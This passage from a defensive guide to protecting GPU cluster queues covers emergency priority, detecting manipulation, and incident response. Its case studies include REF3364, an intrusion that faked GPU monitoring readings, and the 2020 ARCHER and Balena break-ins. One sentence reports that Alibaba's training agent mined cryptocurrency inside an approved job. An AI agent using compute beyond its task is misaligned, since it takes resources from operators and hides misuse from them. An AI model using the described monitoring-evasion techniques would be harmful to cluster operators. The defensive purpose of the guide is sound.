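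A service should not be able to give its own jobs emergency priority. The clinical manager on duty can request it, and the cluster's operator on duty can grant it, each using a personal account and a second login factor. If only one of them can be reached at night, that person could turn on emergency priority for 30 minutes, after which it would end unless the other had confirmed it. An attacker with one stolen account would then have emergency priority for half an hour rather than the rest of the night.

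Each grant should expire automatically. Four hours is a reasonable starting point for a hospital, since it covers most surges and falls within one shift. Both people should have to approve each renewal. After a day, a senior manager should decide whether to buy more capacity or close a less important service. An air force might need longer grants during an operation, but these should still have an end date set in advance.

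GETS, the US government's priority telephone service for officials and emergency workers, takes a more cautious approach. Authorised users enter a personal code to get calls through a congested network, but their calls don't cut off anyone else's. Cluster operators can copy this by not letting the first level of emergency access preempt running jobs, and by requiring separate approval for preemption if the wait is too long.

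The cluster should immediately notify every displaced tenant and name the service that invoked emergency priority, because tenants and hospital staff may be the first to realise that no emergency exists. The operator should rehearse the procedure every few months with a harmless job and time it from the first phone call to the model's first answer. If that takes 40 minutes and the service can wait only ten, the service needs more reserved capacity or a faster fallback. Each rehearsal should run until the grant expires, to check that the scheduler removes the priority.

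## Detect manipulation and restore the queue

Reservations and emergency priority protect a service only if someone notices when they are misused. Honest demand can also cause long waits, so an operator needs signs that distinguish manipulation from an ordinary busy week. The operator also needs a practised procedure for restoring the queue.

### Signs that a busy week does not explain

The thresholds in the table are starting values based on judgement. An operator can test each one on the last three months of records and adjust it until it raises no more alarms than staff can investigate, perhaps two or three a week.

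| Sign | Where to look | Example threshold | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, quota or weight change with no matching request | Scheduler and audit logs, compared with approved requests | One change still unmatched after an hour | An operator fixes something at night and files the request in the morning |
| Many jobs from new identities | Accounting database and account creation dates | Accounts under a week old own more than 10% of waiting GPU-hours | A new course, or a new automated pipeline |
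| Repeated cancellations of one team's work | Cancellation records, failed jobs and logins to compute machines | Six unexplained stops in a week for a team with a tenth of the jobs | A faulty machine, or a bug in the team's own script |
| Declared needs far from actual use | Accounting database and GPU readings | A tenant's ratio of declared to actual GPU-hours moves threefold from its usual level over 20 jobs | A new kind of work, or jobs that crash early |
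| GPUs that draw power while reporting no load | Power meters outside the machine, compared with its own readings | 1 kilowatt above idle for 15 minutes with reported load under 5% | A CPU-only job, or one meter that covers two machines |

Unapproved changes are the most useful of these signs, because a surge of legitimate jobs does not alter a fair-share weight. Checking changes against approvals works only if the approvals are recorded in a system, since every change will look suspicious if staff agree them by phone.

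The cancellation threshold can be calculated from a team's share of the jobs. If a cluster has 20 unexplained stops in a week, a team that owns a tenth of the jobs should have about two of them. The chance that it has six or more is about 1% if the stops fall on jobs at random, so an alert set at six would give a false alarm roughly every nine weeks across ten such teams. A failed machine can stop a dozen jobs at once, so those stops should count as one. The count has to include failures as well as cancellations, because killing a process directly, as the former teammates allege happened at ByteDance, leaves only a failed or hung job in the scheduler's records.

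A sudden change in one tenant's habits is a better sign of manipulation than exceeding a fixed limit on wrong declarations. Such a limit would flag most honest users, since their declared run times are often far off. The check on new identities should run every hour or so, because stolen AI access can produce large charges within hours, as Help Net Security notes, while cryptocurrency miners usually run up a victim's costs slowly.

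One alarm rarely justifies drastic action. Suppose someone manipulates the queue in one week out of 200, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those weeks but also in 5% of ordinary ones. When the sign appears, the chance of manipulation is only about 7%. If a second sign with the same error rates appears in the same week, the chance rises to about 56%, assuming the two signs have separate causes. New accounts and poor run-time estimates can both come from the start of a university term, so that pair is weaker evidence of manipulation than an unapproved priority change and a burst of cancellations.

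### An intrusion that hid its GPU use

Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of a security software company, observed an intrusion in late October 2026 that defeated the usual check for stolen GPU time. It tracks the financially motivated group responsible as REF3364. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) quotes Elastic's report and describes the intrusion. The intruders got in through an exposed Ray job interface. They ran jobs that listed the available GPUs and sent the list to an outside server, then submitted a job that gave them a remote connection. They added their own login key to an account, obtained administrator rights and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on CPUs and GPUs.

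They also altered the monitoring software. Tools that used NVIDIA's standard library to read the GPUs reported 0% load, temperatures between 36 and 46 °C and power between 100 and 200 watts, whatever the GPUs were doing. An idle GPU with a model loaded could show similar figures. Other software hid the mining processes and could reload whenever the machine started, so a restart would not have removed it.

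The job records were harder for the intruders to control. They submitted their first jobs before they had administrator rights, so a copy of each submission sent straight to another machine would have survived anything they did later. An unexplained job that only lists the GPUs is a small event, but on a cluster where every job has an owner, someone could have asked about it.

CyberScoop reports that intruders in the 2025 ShadowRay campaign similarly hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring and disguised their programs as legitimate services, while rival criminal groups fought one another and the real users for computing power.

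An intruder may also stop the readings altogether. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes each GPU's load, memory use, temperature, power and errors. Anyone who could reach the tool over the network could crash it without logging in, and the extra load from the attack could slow jobs on the same machine. Lava, which reported the flaw to NVIDIA, found the tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 servers with over 12,000 GPUs. Hundreds of those servers were vulnerable. Five minutes without readings from a machine should therefore raise an alarm, even though updates or network faults will cause most such gaps.

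### Compare records that one intruder cannot alter together

Someone who controls a machine can falsify whatever that machine reports about itself, but they cannot easily also change the scheduler's off-site records or the readings from a power meter in the rack. Comparing these sources can reveal manipulation that would not show up in any one of them.

| Scheduler's record | Machine's GPU reading | Outside power meter | Likely explanation |
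|---|---|---|---|
| No job | No load | Low | The machine is idle |
| No job | No load | High | Hidden work, or a meter fault |
| Job running | High load | High | Normal work, or misuse inside the job |
| Job running | No load | Low | A hung job, or one that is holding GPUs it does not need |
| Job running | High load | Low | False readings, or a meter fault |

In an invented but realistic example, an eight-GPU machine draws 100 watts per GPU when idle and 700 watts for everything else, so the meter shows 1.5 kilowatts. If someone mines on all eight GPUs at 500 watts each, the meter shows 4.7 kilowatts. If the GPU readings were falsified like those of the victim in REF3364, they would average 150 watts per GPU. That implies a total of only 1.9 kilowatts, and the 2.8-kilowatt gap is easy to notice.

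If the intruder mines on one GPU, however, the meter shows 1.9 kilowatts, exactly what the false readings imply, and the excess over idle is well below the 1-kilowatt threshold. A meter for each machine therefore catches only large thefts. Averaging over a whole day allows a lower threshold, but fans and CPU work then cause more false alarms. The operator has to measure each type of machine when it is idle and when it is busy before any of these checks are useful.

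The comparison also misses mining inside a job that the scheduler has approved, which is what Alibaba's training agent did. The firewall detected that case, so the comparison should also include firewall records. REF3364's software received its commands over Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom. Training machines seldom have a reason to connect to Tor.

Software checks also help. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs describes an NVIDIA product that collects power and load figures from a whole fleet and checks that the servers run the same drivers and settings, which might expose a machine with altered software. But it relies on a program that customers install in their own environment, and a modified file can keep its old version number. An operator should therefore start the machine from a trusted disk and compare its files with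 clean copies.

### May 2020: the operators had to close the machines

Over a few days in May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers across Europe. Duo noted at the time that some of the intrusions shared key characteristics. The best-documented closure was at ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, hosted by the University of Edinburgh. It was offline from 11 to 21 May, according to Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*. Ten days on a machine with 118,080 processor cores is about 28 million core-hours, minus the work of any jobs that finished after access closed.

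At first the operators chose a milder response. TechNadu's *The “ARCHER” Supercomputer in the UK Suffered a Security Breach* (2020) reports that running and queued jobs could continue, but nobody could log in or submit new ones. The operators then said that normal service would not return before 15 May, and it returned six days after that. The Independent reports that ARCHER's owners had put off replacing it because researchers needed it for work on the pandemic.

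The closure barely shows in ARCHER's monthly utilisation, which was 83% in April and 80% in May, presumably because the calculation excludes days when the machine was unavailable. An audit that uses utilisation to measure a cluster's availability could therefore miss a ten-day outage.

The University of Bath closed a much smaller machine, Balena, which had 3,000 cores and 400 users. Davenport, who ran the response, gives a timeline in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). On the evening of 12 May, staff had found an account with access from elsewhere but no sign that the intruder had administrator rights. The system administrator suggested blocking outgoing access, and Davenport authorised it three minutes later. By the next afternoon, the administrator believed that the intruder had taken over the machine. It went offline at 15:27 and returned nine days later.

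Other sites fared similarly. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) recorded on 26 May that most of the systems under a heading covering ARCHER, Cirrus and DiRAC had been down. Press reports at the time said the intruders wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport doubts this and thinks mining may have been camouflage. None of these accounts describes anyone reordering a queue, but every user still lost their place because the operators could not trust the machines.

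### Close the cluster or contain one tenant

Containment means disabling one tenant's accounts, holding its jobs and disconnecting the machines they used from the network, while other tenants keep working. It suits a hostile tenant or a stolen account with ordinary rights, provided that logs stored elsewhere show what the account did. Closing the cluster is better if an intruder has administrator rights on a machine that holds a shared key, or if nobody can explain how the intruder got those rights, as happened at Bath. Staff there never learned which flaw the intruder had used, and they brought Balena back without any guarantee that they had fixed it.

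Closing a cluster creates a shortage of computing time that lasts far longer than the closure. Suppose a cluster is normally 80% busy and its users keep preparing jobs during a ten-day closure. When it reopens, enough jobs will be waiting to fill it for eight days, and clearing them with the spare 20% of capacity will take 40 days. On a cluster that is normally 90% busy, the backlog will take 90 days to clear. The real backlog will be smaller because some users will give up or move elsewhere.

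A rough calculation can help with the choice. Suppose closing now costs ten days. Containing costs the equivalent of one day, but if it fails, the operator has to close later for 20 days because there is more to clean. If p is the chance that containment fails, it costs less on average when

1 + 20p < 10

so p has to be below 45%. In May 2020, with several centres affected and the flaw unknown, the chance of failure was surely higher than that. At a company where one departing employee has cancelled a rival's jobs, it is probably lower. The calculation leaves out stolen data and altered models, so a hospital or an air force should insist on a much smaller chance of failure before it tries containment.

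ARCHER first blocked logins while letting jobs continue, which is a reasonable compromise for the hour or two when nobody knows how far an intruder got. This saves running work but also leaves any hidden program running, so the operator should block outgoing connections as well. Doing so also protects other clusters from attacks like the second ShadowRay campaign, which The Hacker News (2025) describes as a self-spreading botnet.

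### Respond in an order that keeps essential work running

First, one person has to take charge, with the authority to close the cluster without waiting for a committee. At Bath, 14 hours passed between the first warning email, which had a weak subject line, and the request that Davenport lead the response.

The operator should protect essential jobs before any general password change, because a model server that relies on an old credential may stop when someone revokes it. The operator should already have a short list of these jobs, with the owner, machines and fallback for each. The next steps are to check that their reservations and quotas match the approved ones, move them off machines that ran suspect jobs, and issue them new credentials. If no machine can be trusted, the jobs go to the second provider or the local model.

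**Freeze priority changes.** From this point, two named people should have to approve any change to priorities, quotas, weights or reservations. They should save a copy of the current settings before correcting anything, because the altered values are evidence. Scripts and AI agents that submit or reprioritise jobs should stop. The freeze must not block the automatic expiry of emergency priority, or an attacker who has been granted it will keep it.

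**Revoking credentials.** An intruder who gained administrator access may also hold ordinary accounts, so removing the administrator access is not enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes a mining operation, found by the security company Group-IB in May 2026, that gained full control and then spread to several ordinary accounts. Anyone who cleaned up only the administrator account would have seen the miner come back. Open sessions also have to end, because changing a password does not log anyone out.

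The login keys that many researchers use are harder to judge because, as Davenport explains, an administrator has only the public half of a user's key and cannot tell whether the user protects the private half with a passphrase. A researcher may also have accounts at several centres, and an intruder can learn where to go next from the files that make moving between them convenient. ARCHER's operators therefore reset every password and key, and then required both at each login. Requests that users could make through its self-service system rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

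Bath chose a narrower reset, which depends on accurate login records. It required new passwords only from people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May, because the university was about to hold its first online examinations and a reset for all 25,000 users could have disrupted them. Davenport considers this good judgement but admits that the team should have been clearer about which users were affected.

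Revoking stolen keys hurts thieves. Help Net Security describes a resale service for stolen AI access that announced several outages to its customers. The outages probably happened because victims had found the break-ins and revoked the keys.

Operators should hold suspect jobs rather than delete them. A held job stays in the records but cannot start, and if it proves legitimate, its owner has only been delayed. Deleting it would destroy evidence, and on a cluster where priority grows with a job's age, the owner would also lose their place in the queue. The operator should check whether the scheduler counts held time towards age, and correct the priority by hand if it doesn't.

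Running jobs are harder to handle because killing one can destroy the best evidence. The miner that Group-IB found, for example, deleted its own file from disk and kept running in memory. It is better to cut the machine off from the network, suspend the job and copy the memory before killing the job. A job that is damaging other tenants' work, for example by causing GPU errors, should be stopped at once, even if evidence is lost.

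**The operator should rebuild the queue from trusted records**, because attackers may have altered the logs on an affected machine. During the 2020 intrusions, another British centre warned Bath that it had found what was probably a toolkit for altering logs. In the operation that Group-IB studied, the attackers stopped the logging services and tampered with login records. The operator should choose a time before the earliest known sign of trouble, restore the weights, quotas and roles that were in force then, and list the waiting jobs from copies of the job records stored elsewhere. Wrongly cancelled jobs should return to the queue with their original submission times. Each tenant should confirm its own list before its jobs run, which will also reveal jobs that nobody recognises.

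Usage records need correcting too. If a thief ran 2,000 GPU-hours under a researcher's name, fair-share scheduling will count them against the researcher, whose jobs may wait longer for weeks unless the operator subtracts the stolen hours.

Staff should check every model trained, evaluated or stored on the cluster since the earliest time the intruder could have entered, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. They can compare each model file with a copy kept elsewhere and rerun its evaluations on clean machines. They should look as carefully for evaluations that never ran as for bad results.

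An evaluation can miss a change that affects only a few chosen inputs, so retraining an important model is safer if it is quick, as with the fraud detector's three-hour update. For a run that takes weeks, it is sensible to go back to the last checkpoint from before the incident and accept the loss of later work. ARCHER's operators did something similar with storage, returning the machine's local file systems to their state before the break-in and scanning the others for compromised files. Rolling back removes tampering, but it also discards legitimate results from the same days, so users need a chance to report what is missing.

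### Rehearse it, with a mark for passing

Bath had no incident plan for its cluster. The manager was on paternity leave, and emails about the incident went to spam folders. The team tried to rebuild the cluster with a newer version of the operating system but had trouble with the file system, so they returned to an updated copy of the old version. Users were well informed, but news reached the university's leadership so slowly that the chief executive was, in Davenport's words, "pretty angry". A rehearsal could have exposed most of these ordinary failures.

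A useful exercise takes half a day on a test partition and includes a few harmless events that the staff on duty do not know about in advance. The organiser changes a test job's priority without a request, cancels one test team's jobs six times, submits small jobs from new accounts, and swaps one test model for an altered copy. The organiser can also run a harmless GPU program and enter zeros for that machine in a copy of the monitoring data to simulate false readings. This tests the comparison with the power meter without changing the machine's own software.

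| Stage | The team passes if |
|---|---|
| Detection | It reports every planted event within an hour, without a hint |
| Essential jobs | The protected test service stays within its normal waiting limit throughout |
| Freeze | Within 15 minutes of the alarm, a priority change by one operator alone fails |
| Credentials | The test account's password, key, token and open session all stop working within 30 minutes |
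| Suspect jobs | No job disappears, and an innocent one starts in its proper turn after release |
| Rebuilt queue | It matches a copy that the organiser saved beforehand, including owners, submission times and quotas |
| Models | Staff find the altered model, and no unchecked one goes into service |

The times are judgements, and an operator should shorten them if the cluster's services can't wait that long. Leaving a legitimate job out of the rebuilt queue should count as a failure even if everything else goes well, because the job's owner may not notice for days.

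Staff should do some practice runs by telephone, without the usual administrator or email. In others, they should practise a full closure, including reinstalling at least one machine from clean copies. If each machine takes 45 minutes and staff can reinstall eight at a time, a 64-machine cluster takes six hours to reinstall. Testing and support add more time, and ARCHER2's *CSE Report 2Q2020* (2020) records that its software support team was heavily involved when ARCHER came back.

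The contact list matters as much as the technical steps. The warning to ARCHER went from the Jülich supercomputing centre to the manufacturer Cray in Germany, then to Cray in Britain, and only then to Edinburgh. Davenport criticises this chain, and also criticises the larger British centres for keeping information to themselves. During the exercise, someone should call a neighbouring centre and the hardware supplier to check whether the numbers still work and who answers at night.

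After a real incident, the operator also needs to know when the queue has recovered. ARCHER's operators used a scheduling coefficient, run time ÷ (run time + wait), which is the inverse of the slowdown in the trace-replay test. A job that waits four hours and then runs for four scores 0.5. The operator can compare the scores for each job size with those from the month before the incident. If small jobs are back to normal but whole-machine jobs still score half what they did, the backlog is still delaying the tenants who need the most GPUs, and it may be worth adding a fixed window for large jobs until the backlog clears.
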